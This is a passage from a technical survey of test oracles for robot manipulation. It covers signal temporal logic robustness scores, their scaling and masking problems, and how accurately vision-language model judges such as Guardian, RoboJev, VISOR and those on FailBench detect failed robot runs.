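| 3 s | 12 | 18 | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| 6 s | 27 | 3 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
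| 9 s | 4 | 26 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| **Score** | | **minimum: 3** | | **maximum: 0.03** |

The distance margin is negative for most of the run, which is normal for a goal that the robot has not reached yet. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in a robot that monitors its own robustness and replans when something goes wrong. A low score triggers a new plan only if it comes from a safety or failure condition, such as a collision or a slipping object. For an ordinary goal, the robot waits until the time window has passed.

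The robustness of the whole formula is the smaller of 3 and 0.03, which is 0.03. The cup was comfortably inside the 5-centimetre limit and the tilt came closer to failing, but the score suggests that the robot only just reached the right place. The distance margin is the smaller number only because it is measured in metres. In millimetres it would be 30, and the robustness would be the tilt margin of 3.

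Dividing each margin by its threshold removes the units:

tilt: (30 − 27) ÷ 30 = 0.1

distance: (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ 0.05 = 0.6

The score is now 0.1, which correctly reflects that the tilt is the weak point. Dividing by a positive number never changes a margin's sign, so the run still passes.

In STL, a small positive score indicates a near miss. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. One run peaks at about 119.6 in that period and scores +0.42, while another reaches 120.2 and scores −0.21. A true-or-false monitor would report a pass and a failure without showing that the two runs are almost the same.

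One can also use the robustness score to set doubtful cases aside. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a drone policy on pairs of simulated flights, one that clearly satisfied a rule and one that clearly violated it.

### How one requirement hides another

With the raw margins, the tilt in the cup example could rise from 27 to 29.9 degrees without changing the score, because the distance margin of 0.03 would still be the smaller one until the tilt passed 29.97 degrees. The score would therefore give a search almost no indication that the cup was close to the tilt limit.

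Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) call this the scale problem in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*. Their example is a car whose speed must be above 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 times a minute. The engine margin can be in the thousands while the speed margin is in the tens, so one can completely mask the other. Measuring engine speed per hour would make this worse, since the threshold would become 240,000. Replacing the minimum and maximum with multiplication and addition doesn't solve the problem. Their search instead chooses which requirement to try to violate at each stage, so it never has to compare the margins.

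Dividing by the threshold is simpler, but it assumes that a tilt 10 per cent below its limit is as worrying as a distance 10 per cent below its limit, and an owner may not agree. It also fails when the threshold is zero. If the gap between the cup and the wine glass must stay above zero, for example, the tester has to choose another scale, such as the width of the cup.

Rescaling the margins does not prevent masking either. Suppose the robot tilts the cup to 45 degrees and then stops 20 centimetres from the cup's target position. The scaled tilt margin is −0.5 and the scaled distance margin is −3, so the formula scores −3. A robot that stopped at the same point but kept the cup level would also score −3, so the score does not reveal the spill.

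The obvious remedy is to keep a separate score for each requirement, as Peng and colleagues keep task success separate from safety. When a run violates a requirement, the monitor of Torshizi and colleagues reports which one, when and by how much. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues record the critical time, the moment that determines the final score. In the cup example, it would be six seconds into the run, when the tilt was 27 degrees. A reviewer of thousands of rollouts could use the critical time to go straight to the relevant part of each video.

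### Other ways to combine the margins

The minimum and maximum also make the score harder to optimise. They ignore every value except one, and the slope of the score changes abruptly when a different requirement or moment starts to determine it. Researchers have therefore proposed several replacements, but each involves a trade-off.

**Smooth versions.** One common approximation replaces the minimum of the margins m₁, m₂, … with a formula that every margin affects:

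−(1/k) × ln(e^(−k·m₁) + e^(−k·m₂) + …)

A larger k brings the result closer to the true minimum, but if k is too small, the sign can be wrong. If a cup stays at exactly 27 degrees for 100 time steps, its scaled margin is always 0.1. With k = 10 the formula gives −0.36, a false alarm. With k = 100 it gives 0.05, which has the right sign.

Torshizi and colleagues use a weighted average that can be wrong in the other direction. It gives the smallest margins the most weight, and a constant, set to 30, controls how strong this weighting is. If the cup is at 27 degrees for 99 steps and at 30.3 degrees for one, the average is about +0.08 despite the violation. This may be acceptable for steering a robot, which is their use, but an oracle that used this average could miss a brief violation.

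Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) proposed an averaged score for planning a robot's movements. For formulas without "or", it turns planning into a problem that computers can solve efficiently. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) addresses averaging for continuous-time signals. Averaging is risky for an oracle because a long good period can outweigh a short bad one. If a cup spends 99 steps at 10 degrees and one step upside down, a plain average of its tilt margins is still about 18 degrees. Some averaged measures guard against this by keeping the correct sign.

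The ordinary score does not reflect how close a run came to missing a deadline. If one robot puts the bowl in the drawer after 10 seconds and another does so just before the 26-second limit, both get the same score as long as the bowl ends up in the same position. Donzé and Maler therefore define time robustness, which measures how far events could shift in time before the verdict changed. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) distinguishes synchronous and asynchronous versions and shows that the sign is reliable for both. But time robustness depends only on when the cup's tilt crossed the limit, not on how far the cup tilted, and the score jumps at each crossing.

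Donzé and Maler measure margins in both space and time by calculating the time margin that remains for each required margin in space. *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) defines a measure of the changes in space and time that a run can tolerate together. The drawback is that a run no longer has a single score, so ranking runs requires deciding how many degrees of tilt margin equal one second of time margin.

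*Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues, 2021), an early comparison from Bosch, tabulates the properties of six robustness measures. In the table below, a measure rewards partial progress if improving one requirement raises the overall score even when another requirement has a lower score. This property reduces masking.

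| Measure | Correct sign | Rewards partial progress | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (minimum and maximum) | yes | no | Abrupt changes |
| Log-sum-exponential (the first smooth formula above) | no | no | Can give the wrong verdict |
| "Smooth" | yes | no | Needs tuning for each problem |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | yes | yes | Signals need a common range |
| "Avg", which combines space and time | yes | yes | Cannot place one temporal operator inside another |
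| "NEW", a weighted average | yes | yes | Someone must choose the weighting |

The same comparison lists the ordinary measure as "scale-invariant", meaning only that multiplying every margin by 10 multiplies the score by 10. The scale problem remains because changing metres to millimetres multiplies only one margin.

Dhonthi and colleagues then used the measures to tune the movements of a simulated Panda arm. The arm had to visit three regions, each within its own time window, and an optimiser adjusted nine numbers that set the positions and durations of its movements. Each experiment allowed 60 attempts of about 25 minutes each. With Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the score, the "Smooth" measure did best, with about 30 per cent of attempts meeting every requirement, compared with about 13 per cent for the ordinary measure. With CMA-ES, an evolutionary method,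 "NEW" did best at about 7 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the ordinary measure.

The choice of optimiser therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of measure. The results are only indirect evidence for failure searches, because the optimiser was used to make the arm succeed and the task involved no objects or learned policy.

### The bowl-pushing study

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, applied the ordinary measure to six learned policies on a physical robot. A Franka arm had to push a bowl of fake fruit to a particular area of a table. The researchers preferred the arm not to touch the table while it pushed, so they wrote this rule:

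□((contact > 100) → (z > 0.25))

Here z is the height of the end of the arm, and the contact signal comes from a sensor there. The sensor reads about 20 when the arm touches nothing and more than 500 when it touches something. The scoring rule for "if, then" makes the score at each moment the larger of 100 − contact and z − 0.25. The run's score is the lowest of these.

If the arm never touches anything, the first value is about 100 − 20, so the run scores about 80. During contact, the first value falls below −400 and the height determines the score. Heights differ from 0.25 by only a small fraction, so these runs score close to 0. When plotted, the runs therefore formed two clusters, and the graded formula behaved almost like a true-or-false test of whether the arm had touched the bowl.

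Runs scored 80 when the arm missed the bowl, because the rule never applied, so these high scores do not show that those runs were safe. Policy 5 missed nine times, more than any other policy, and so had the most runs with this score. Averaging over all the runs would have raised policy 5's score for failing at the task. Peng and colleagues had the same problem with robots that seemed safe because they never touched anything.

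Scaling only partly helps. For an invented run in which the lowest height during contact is 0.27, the raw score is 0.02, 4,000 times smaller than 80. After dividing by the thresholds, the two scores are 0.08 and 0.8. But the sensor's readings are still either about 20 or above 500, with little in between, so they can't be used to tell how close the arm came to touching the bowl, whereas a distance measurement could.

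When Kress-Gazit and colleagues enlarged the lower cluster of the plot, they could see which runs had broken the height rule and by how much. Policy 1 broke it most often.

They also used a graded score to compare two policies that placed an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and the second in 14. The rule behind the score required the gripper to be low when it closed. Among successful runs, the second policy had the better margins. It also picked up the bar in all 20 attempts, while six of the first policy's seven failures involved a missed grasp or a dropped bar. Small margins in the first policy's successful runs thus went with failures in its other runs, which is the kind of link a tester hopes to find from near misses. However, the researchers wrote the rule after noticing that one policy's grasps looked more stable, so it did not predict the difference.

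For this rule, they deliberately multiplied the gripper measurement by 1,000, so runs in which an arm never closed its gripper scored about 9 and stood apart from the rest. This made the plot easier to read, but the same scaling would mislead an optimiser.

### Which household requirements have a signal

STL is most useful when a requirement depends on a quantity that changes gradually as the robot gets closer to breaking it.

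| Requirement | Natural signal |
|---|---|
| Keep the cup upright | Tilt |
| Stay clear of the wine glass | Smallest gap between the robot or its load and the glass |
| Do not squeeze the egg too hard | Grip force |
| Close the drawer | How far it is still open |
| Close the jar before lifting it | Time between closing and lifting |
| Let go of the cup | None: the gripper has released it or it has not |
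| Touch nothing clean after raw chicken | None for contamination, though the gap to each clean object can warn of contact |
| Bring the right mug | None |

Some of these signals vary on only one side of the limit. The gap to the wine glass shrinks to zero on contact and can't shrink further, so it distinguishes a near miss from a pass at a safe distance, but not a light touch from a hard blow. The tester needs a force signal to measure how hard the contact was.

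Many detailed instructions have natural signals. Torshizi and colleagues created 49 test cases by adding requirements to LIBERO tasks. Of these, 23 are spatial, such as keeping out of a region, and 11 concern timing, such as waiting or meeting a deadline. Eight are logical, such as doing things in a particular order, and seven combine several kinds. They chose these cases to suit a system built on STL, so the mix of requirements in an ordinary kitchen may be different.

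A gradual signal can also help explain a failure. In another of their experiments, a ketchup bottle prevented a drawer from closing. The robustness score stopped improving while the drawer was still open, which suggested an obstruction. The robot eventually succeeded in 11 of 20 trials when its planner had a log of the failed attempt, and in 4 of 20 without the log. The log also contained images and other measurements, so the improvement can't be attributed to the score alone.

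To check for the wrong mug, a tester can assign +1 to the right object and −1 to any other. The formula then gives the correct verdict, but these two values can't show a near miss. If the other margins are divided by their thresholds, as in the cup example, +1 never lowers the score of a passing run, and −1 makes any run fail.

Measuring the distance from the requested red mug to the shelf doesn't help much either. If the robot delivers the blue mug and leaves the red one where it was, it gets the same score as if it had never moved. Measuring how close the gripper came to the blue mug might not distinguish a robot that reached past it to get the red one from a robot that almost picked it up by mistake.

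The formula also relies on a separate source to identify the mugs. In simulation, Torshizi and colleagues read each object's identity from privileged state. On their physical arm, a vision module labels the objects and a depth camera locates them. If the module labels the blue mug as the red one, a run that delivers the wrong mug can get a high score.

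## Vision-language models as judges of robot video

On a real robot, an STL rule needs a vision module just to tell which mug is red. A vision-language model (VLM) can instead judge the whole run from the instruction and a recording.

The main argument for a VLM judge is that it needs only a video and an instruction. Any robot with a camera can record the video, and the same judge works for new instructions as soon as a search generates them. *OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) tests policies in video generated by a neural network, where there are no object poses for evaluating a predicate.

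The other argument is that a VLM can judge a task partly by what people mean by it, because it has learned from huge numbers of captioned images how people use words like "inside". For example, it might well reject the straw across the rim of a cup, which a RoboCasa365 check counted as inside. Song and colleagues relied on this ability when they had a model review images in their audit of benchmark checks.

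### What a camera adds to joint data

A real robot already records how its joints move, and a tester could try to judge success from that data. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* tested this approach on a simulated two-armed robot that either handed over a cube or put a peg into a socket. A simple check based on joint data selected 500 apparently successful runs of each task, but 238 of the cube runs and 159 of the peg runs had failed.

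The study then trained two small classifiers to find these false successes. One used joint velocities from the whole run, and the other used only the final camera image.

| Task | Failures caught from joint data | Failures caught from the final image |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over a cube | 97% | 99% |
| Insert a peg | 65% | 94% |

A failed handover changes the load on the arm, which affects how the joints move. A badly placed peg affects the motion less, but its position is visible in the image. The joint-data figures are probably too high for a real robot, because some of the velocity differences were about one part in a thousand and would be lost in the noise of real sensors.

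The image classifier was much simpler than a VLM, using just three numbers for the object's horizontal position, vertical position and visible area in the image. Its result shows that the final image contains the answer, but not that a VLM would find it. Navasardyan and colleagues found that VLM judges do poorly on assembly tasks.

### From single-task detectors to general judges

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated success detection as a yes-or-no question about a short video. They fine-tuned Flamingo, an early VLM, and compared it with detectors that engineers had built for particular tasks.

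On a real arm that inserted and removed gears, the specialised detectors were more accurate than Flamingo under familiar conditions. For inserting a medium gear, the specialised detector had a balanced accuracy of 98.4 per cent and Flamingo 94.4. With a different camera, the specialised detector fell to 53.1 per cent, close to chance, while Flamingo reached 89.8. Flamingo's tolerance of the camera change is useful for a failure search, which may move the camera or the lamp on purpose.

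New tasks were much harder. In a simulated house, Flamingo scored 59 per cent on kinds of task absent from its training, and the specialised detector was at chance. Before fine-tuning, Flamingo was close to chance throughout the house tests. People scored only about 88 per cent on this test because they disagreed about what counted as success.

REFLECT, from the same year, gave its language model only text, while AHA, a year later, used a VLM that took images as input. General-purpose models have since become strong competitors. On execution examples from REFLECT's dataset, AHA was right 64 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, which had no special training on robot failures, was right 80 per cent of the time, and Guardian, from Pacaud and colleagues, 86 per cent.

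### How a judge reaches a verdict

**Frames and cameras.** Most judges receive only a sample of the video. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a judge that receives ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera. Guardian receives images from before and after each step. AHA and I-FailSense (Grislain and colleagues) combine their frames into a single grid. Pacaud and colleagues compared grids with separate images using several cameras, and accuracy on execution rose from 74 per cent with a grid to 83 per cent with separate images.

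The final frame is often not enough to judge whether a run succeeded. On robots and laboratories outside its specialised training, RoboJev had an AUROC of 0.890 with ten frames and 0.776 with only final frames. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. Ten frames can still miss brief events, because in a 26-second run they are almost three seconds apart, which is long enough for the robot to bump a wine glass and move on.

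VISOR, the test oracle built by Saurabh and colleagues, uses a short prompt. It consists of a note that the images are frames in order, the task instruction, and a request for "Successful" or "Failure" in a fixed format. The team left out worked examples because they would have increased the input from about 7,000 tokens to 64,000. RoboJev uses a stricter definition of success, under which the task must be complete at the end of the attempt, and dropping an object or doing the wrong task counts as a failure. A tester who cares about spills could add a sentence about them to the prompt, which is much easier than programming a new predicate.

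**Reasoning.** Some judges write out their reasoning before they answer. Guardian describes the images and then compares them with the instruction. This raised its accuracy from 80 to 83 per cent on execution and from 78 to 84 per cent on plans, but increased the time per example from 0.68 to 4.3 seconds. When Guardian was trained on written reasoning but answered directly, it kept much of the benefit at the original speed, scoring 81 per cent on execution and 83 per cent on plans.

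The written reasoning also helps people see why a judge was wrong. In a human review of 300 examples, Guardian's answer always matched its reasoning. Depending on the dataset, 68 to 93 per cent of its errors began with an incorrect description of the images. Longer reasoning is unlikely to help much if the judge has already misread the scene.

**The score.** Before a VLM produces a word, it gives every possible next token a raw score. RoboJev uses only the scores for "true" and "false", written z₁ and z₀, and converts them into a probability of success:

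p = e^((z₁ + b₁)/T) ÷ (e^((z₀ + b₀)/T) + e^((z₁ + b₁)/T))

The corrections b₀ and b₁ are almost zero in the released model. The temperature T controls how confident the result is. If "true" leads "false" by 2, a temperature of 1 gives a probability of 0.88, and RoboJev's temperature of 0.9 gives 0.90.

Chen chose the temperature by comparing scores with known outcomes on runs kept out of training. The aim is calibration, meaning that about 90 per cent of runs with a score of 0.9 are successes. Changing the temperature doesn't change how the judge ranks the runs, so it can't fix a bad ranking. A tester who is more concerned about missing failures can pass only runs that score above, say, 0.8 instead of the usual 0.5, but this will cause more false alarms.

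Reading two scores takes RoboJev about 0.26 seconds per run on one H100 processor, which costs $0.19 per thousand runs. At that rate, judging the 3,200 rollouts in the search by Zhao and colleagues would cost about 60 cents, excluding video processing, compared with almost $100 at VISOR's price.

### Guardian and invented failures

Robot datasets contain many successes and few failures, so Pacaud and colleagues made most of the failure examples for Guardian by altering the movements, instructions or final images of successful demonstrations. They also played some successes backwards, so that opening a drawer became closing it. This added about 20 per cent more successful demonstrations. A larger VLM was given the reason for each failure and wrote the reasoning that Guardian learned from.

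On tests with a real UR5 arm, the model improved only when its training included both simulated and real examples. It was right 73 per cent of the time before this training, 72 per cent after training on simulated examples alone, 68 per cent after real examples alone, and 83 per cent after both.

Across four datasets, Guardian recognised 91 per cent of successful executions and 76 per cent of failed ones. Its results varied widely by type of failure:

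| Execution failure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| No progress | 96% |
| Imprecise grasp or push | 89% |
| Gripper does not close | 86% |
| Wrong object | 85% |
| Wrong state or placement | 61% |

The 85 per cent for wrong objects is encouraging, because STL margins and general safety rules do little to detect that failure. The VLM is weakest at judging placement, which is what predicates measure best. A tester in simulation could therefore use a VLM to check the object's identity and a predicate to check its position. However, when Guardian checked written plans instead of executions, it caught only 63 per cent of the plans with the wrong object.

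Most of these test failures were artificial too. Of the 2,293 execution examples in the four datasets, 2,000 came from the same process of altering demonstrations. On executions from a policy running on the UR5 arm, Guardian was right 77 per cent of the time, no better than GPT-4o.

### Runs that do the wrong task well

Grislain and colleagues trained I-FailSense on semantic misalignment, in which the robot competently performs a different task from the one it was given. They paired half of their successful recordings with another instruction from the same category, such as "lift the red block" for a recording of the robot lifting the blue one.

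I-FailSense reached 91 per cent accuracy in simulation with one camera. On real recordings, its best result after further training on real examples was 74 per cent, while Qwen2.5-VL, a general model without that training, scored 75 per cent.

Overall accuracy hides how differently the judges fail. The paper's precision and recall figures imply these results with two camera views:

| Judge | Simulation: successes cleared | Simulation: failures caught | Real: successes cleared | Real: failures caught |
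|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 87% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90% | 47% | 60% | 91% |
| I-FailSense | 92% | 84% | 70% | 79% |

Qwen2.5-VL was lenient in simulation and strict on real video, so its errors in one setting are a poor guide to its errors in the other. GPT-4o caught nearly all the failures on real video, but only because it rejected almost everything, including four-fifths of the successes.

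Grislain and colleagues also tested I-FailSense on 400 failures they created with AHA's method, most of them control errors such as a missed grasp. It caught 89 per cent, although they had trained it only on mismatched instructions. This suggests that learning to compare a movement with an instruction helps detect other failures too. But the test contained no successes, so it could not measure false alarms, and a judge that rejected every video would have scored 100 per cent.

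### RoboJev on familiar and unfamiliar robots

RoboJev, released in October 2026, was trained on 52,598 episodes, including real policy failures, successful demonstrations and simulated runs. Two general models from OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, helped label 10,216 of the episodes, so RoboJev may have learned some of those models' mistakes.

RoboJev's home robot is the SO-101, a small arm that appears in its training data. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. RoboJev and its base model, which has had no robot training, received the same frames, while the two commercial models received only four frames per run.

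| Test | RoboJev | Base model | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, all 268 runs | 95.2 | 88.1 | 92.8 | 91.9 |
| SO-101, 80 runs of two tasks left out of training | 92.5 | 91.3 | 96.3 | 92.5 |
| Other laboratories and robots, 459 runs | 78.2 | 79.4 | 79.1 | 73.9 |

The extra training clearly helped RoboJev judge the robot it was trained on, but most of the advantage disappeared on new tasks. On unfamiliar robots and laboratories, RoboJev's AUROC of 0.890 was slightly below the base model's 0.900, a difference that could be due to chance. A team with one robot and a fixed set of tasks may benefit from training its own judge. For a search across many robots, the base model looks at least as good. The result on the training robot may be a little optimistic, because Chen had looked at the test sets while developing the model.

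Calibration was also worse on unfamiliar robots. RoboJev's scores differed from the actual success rate by an average of about 3 percentage points on the SO-101 and 15 on the unfamiliar robots. The scores were often too low, which would tend to cause false alarms. A tester with a new robot should therefore label a sample of its runs before choosing a threshold.

Some videos don't show enough for anyone to judge. Chen had one person label 200 videos shared by other robot owners, and 65 were too unclear to label. RoboJev was right on 93 per cent of the other 135, but that figure is weak evidence of how it would perform on a new collection in which a third of the videos are ambiguous.

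### VISOR and the problem of confident mistakes

Saurabh and colleagues designed VISOR specifically for testing robots. It uses one prompt to have a vision-language model judge whether a run succeeded, and another to have it grade the run's quality as high, medium or low, using rules that human annotators had followed. They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, on 1,032 simulated videos, half of them successes. Each model judged every video ten times.

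These rates follow from the paper's precision and recall:

| Task | GPT-4.1: successes cleared | GPT-4.1: failures caught | Gemini: successes cleared | Gemini: failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move near | 25% | 95% | 73% | 43% |
| Pick up | 54% | 84% | 84% | 46% |
| Put in | 74% | 98% | 65% | 82% |
| Put on | 75% | 97% | 87% | 58% |

GPT-4.1 was usually the stricter judge. On "move near", it rejected three-quarters of the successful runs, while Gemini passed more than half of the failed ones. A search that used GPT-4.1 would therefore report failures in scenes that the policy handled well. Both models had trouble judging distances, and Gemini often passed runs in which the robot had almost finished the task.

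The quality grades were less reliable. GPT-4.1 chose the exact grade in 48 per cent of cases on its best task and 19 per cent on its worst. To measure how serious the errors were, Saurabh and colleagues gave each judgement a distance from the human label:

distance = 2 if the success verdict is wrong, otherwise 0, plus the number of grades between the two labels

The grades run from failure (0) to high quality (3), so grading a failed run as a high-quality success gives the maximum distance of 2 + 3 = 5. GPT-4.1's average distance was between 0.84 and 1.86, depending on the task, and Gemini's was between 1.79 and 2.51. Many of GPT-4.1's wrong grades were therefore close to the right one. However, the judges often missed hesitation, vibration and unstable grasps, which a quality grade should reflect.

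A judge that makes mistakes could still be useful if its uncertainty showed which runs a person should review. VISOR therefore records the probability the model assigns to its verdict. GPT-4.1's average was at least 0.979 on every task and Gemini's was above 0.999, far higher than their accuracy. The probabilities were also poor at identifying mistakes, since the correlation between uncertainty and distance was never above 0.31 and was below 0.1 on most tasks.

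Repeating the question doesn't solve this problem. Both models gave very similar results across the ten repetitions, so a majority vote would often fail to correct a wrong verdict. Saurabh and colleagues suggest combining the two models, which could help because one tends to be too strict and the other too lenient, but they did not test the combination.

### AutoEval on real robots

*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that already uses VLM judges to test policies on real robots. Other researchers can submit a policy over the internet. A WidowX arm attempts the task, a VLM judges the result from the final image, and a second policy resets the scene for the next attempt. Over 24 hours, one station ran about 850 attempts and needed human help three times.

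To prepare a judge for its scene, someone steers the robot through successful and failed states for about ten minutes, collecting roughly 1,000 images, and then labels them. The team fine-tunes a small VLM on these images to answer a question such as "Is the drawer open?" If its accuracy is not above 95 per cent, they add the images it got wrong to the training data and train it again. Some judges can also answer "invalid" instead of success or failure, for example when an object has fallen out of reach.

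AutoEval's success rates for six policies closely matched those from human evaluation, with an average correlation of 0.942. Simulating the same scenes was less reliable. In simulation, the Open π0 policy succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts to put a toy aubergine in a sink. On the real arm, AutoEval and human evaluation both gave 47 successes out of 50.

The judges still made mistakes. A detailed review of 50 attempts at the sink task found that the judge had counted three failures as successes. On a cloth-folding task, AutoEval counted 12 successes in 50 attempts for Open π0, while human evaluators counted 3. For the other policies on that task, the two counts differed by at most two, so an error that depends on how one policy folds the cloth could change its ranking. A person can catch such errors by checking the recordings, which takes one or two minutes for 50 attempts.

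AutoEval gets this accuracy by giving up much of the flexibility that makes VLM judges attractive. Setting up a new scene takes one to three hours of human work, including training the reset policy. The stations keep the lighting constant, and the system doesn't yet support controlled changes to the camera, lighting or surrounding objects. A failure search would need to vary all three, and the team would have to check that each judge stayed accurate under those changes.

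## How often each oracle is wrong and what that does to a failure count

AutoEval trains a new judge for every scene. Testers can't do this in a failure search, so they need to know how well a judge does on robots and tasks it wasn't trained on, which FailBench measures.

### FailBench

Navasardyan and colleagues took their 2,197 attempts from 14 public datasets, 12 of them recorded on real robots. Each attempt comes with an instruction, a recording and the original team's outcome label. There are 1,021 successes and 1,176 failures. About three-quarters of the failures happened naturally, and in the rest someone staged the mistake or altered the recording afterwards. The researchers inspected about a quarter of the clips and replaced those whose labels were wrong or unclear, so the benchmark is probably a little easier than an unfiltered collection.

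The best of the 13 judges, Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77. Gemma-4-31B, which anyone can download, scored 0.75, GPT-4o scored 0.69, and the weakest judges were at chance. These averages cover 13 of the 14 datasets and leave out REFLECT, because balanced accuracy requires both successes and failures and REFLECT's 30 kitchen recordings are all failures. REFLECT is small, but its recordings are the most like household work. Gemini 3 Flash caught 40 per cent of its failures and Gemma-4-31B caught 73 per cent.

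Scores varied widely between datasets. Gemma reached 0.95 on real-robot videos from RoboFAC but only 0.58 on REASSEMBLE, in which people steer an arm through precise assembly work. No judge exceeded 0.60 on REASSEMBLE. Navasardyan and colleagues looked through many of the errors, without counting each type, and concluded that judges do well when the outcome depends on which object moved and badly when it depends on whether two things made contact. If they are right, a judge would usually detect that the robot had brought the wrong mug but might miss a jar lid resting on the rim instead of screwed on.

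Five of the judges were specialists, which their developers had trained to detect robot failures. All five scored below the general-purpose models they were built from:

| Specialist | Mean balanced accuracy | Same measure for its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense (a version of I-FailSense) | 0.503 | 0.506 |

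The differences for Guardian and FailSense are too small to mean much. But Guardian's average includes two datasets from its own developers, on which it beat its base model. Without those datasets, Guardian scored 0.596 and its base model 0.639. The specialists seem to have learned the robots, cameras and kinds of failure in their training data and become somewhat less accurate on others.

### A published score that came from the class balance

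RoboFAC-7B's developers reported that it judged 80.6 per cent of real-robot videos correctly, but in FailBench its accuracy was close to chance. Navasardyan and colleagues traced the difference to the mix of outcomes in the original test, which had 960 failures and 244 successes. A judge that always answered "failure" would have been right 79.7 per cent of the time. On 60 balanced clips from the same source, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

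ViFailback's test has the same problem. It contains 445 failures and 55 successes, so always answering "failure" would score 89 per cent. One general model's reported score was 90 per cent. In a failure search most rollouts usually succeed, and a judge that almost always answers "failure" would report nearly all of these successes as failures.

### Which way the judges lean

The strongest judges seem to have the opposite tendency. Navasardyan and colleagues read Gemma's written reasoning and found that it often included a doubtful observation but still concluded that the robot had succeeded. On a failed stacking attempt, the reasoning ended, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another clip, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl stayed empty, but the reasoning stated that the apple was clearly visible inside it. This evidence comes from an informal reading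 of one model's reasoning.

Other studies also found that judges miss failures. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that a judge used in building RoboTwin 2.0 passed 61 of 101 failed runs, and that every error by Thea, an otherwise accurate judge, was a missed failure. But some judges are too strict. Wu and Gao tested theirs on 100 real-robot clips, half of them successes, and it caught 90 per cent of the failures but cleared only 66 per cent of the successes. GPT-4.1 was also usually too strict in the VISOR experiments.

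The wording of the task can change a verdict too. The same survey describes a test in which GPT-5.1 graded recordings against several paraphrases of their instructions. Its verdict on the same recording changed between success and failure in 15 per cent of cases when the paraphrases used different vocabulary, and in 30 per cent when they switched between describing the action and describing the goal. In another experiment, researchers used three demonstrations to tune a judge's prompt. The share of failures it passed fell from 26 per cent to zero, but it then passed only 69 per cent of the successes. A tester therefore has to measure a judge's errors with the exact prompt that the search will use.

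### Attempts to improve the verdicts

Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464. Navasardyan and colleagues take this as evidence that more reasoning doesn't help, but the evidence is weak because difficult clips could cause both the long reasoning and the mistakes. A better test would give the same model the same clips with different limits on its reasoning.

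Cropping worked better. A model looks at four frames and the instruction, then draws a box around the region that should show whether the task succeeded. The judge sees only that region. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose by almost 0.11 on one simulated dataset where the important object was small, but fell on three others. On assembly, accuracy rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

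A majority vote of the three best judges scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. If the video doesn't show whether a part is seated, adding more judges won't help much. Four of the datasets also contain force or sound recordings, which none of the judges received.

### Scores for newer models

FailBench appeared in September 2026, but its panel of models predates the strongest ones of late 2026. Chen's RoboJev tests include several newer models. GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 93.3 per cent on the SO-101 arm and 77.8 per cent on unfamiliar robots and laboratories. On the unfamiliar set, Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were all close to Gemini 3 Flash's average on FailBench.

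The two evaluations share some sources, so their scores can be roughly compared. Chen's SO-101 runs come from ArmnetBench, and Gemini 3 Flash scored only 0.71 on that source in FailBench. The newer models' higher scores in Chen's test suggest a large improvement, but FailBench used rollouts from only the most successful policy in ArmnetBench, whose failures may be harder to spot. The unfamiliar-laboratory clips come from the Robometer project. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83 on that source in FailBench, better than any of the newer models did in Chen's test. However, FailBench used an easier selection of clips, leaving out partial successes and footage from a moving camera, and the newer models received only four frames per run.

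Astra and Sol both scored 96.3 per cent on the two tasks that Chen left out of RoboJev's training, unclipping a cable and putting a ring on a peg, so they can handle at least some insertion tasks. Their performance on FailBench's assembly clips is still unknown.

### When most reported failures are false

A search for rare failures needs a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose a policy truly fails in 1 per cent of 10,000 rollouts, and a judge performs as Guardian did across its developers' four datasets, catching 76 per cent of failures and raising false alarms on 9 per cent of successes.

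| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge reports a failure** | 76 | 891 | 967 |
| **Judge passes the rollout** | 24 | 9,009 | 9,033 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

About 8 per cent of the reported failures (76 of 967) are real. The judge's verdicts give a failure rate of 9.7 per cent, nearly ten times the true rate, even though 91 per cent of them are correct.

The same judge is much more useful when failures are common:

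| True failure rate | Reported failure rate | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.7% | 8% |
| 3% | 11.0% | 21% |
| 10% | 15.7% | 48% |
| 30% | 29.1% | 78% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 89% |

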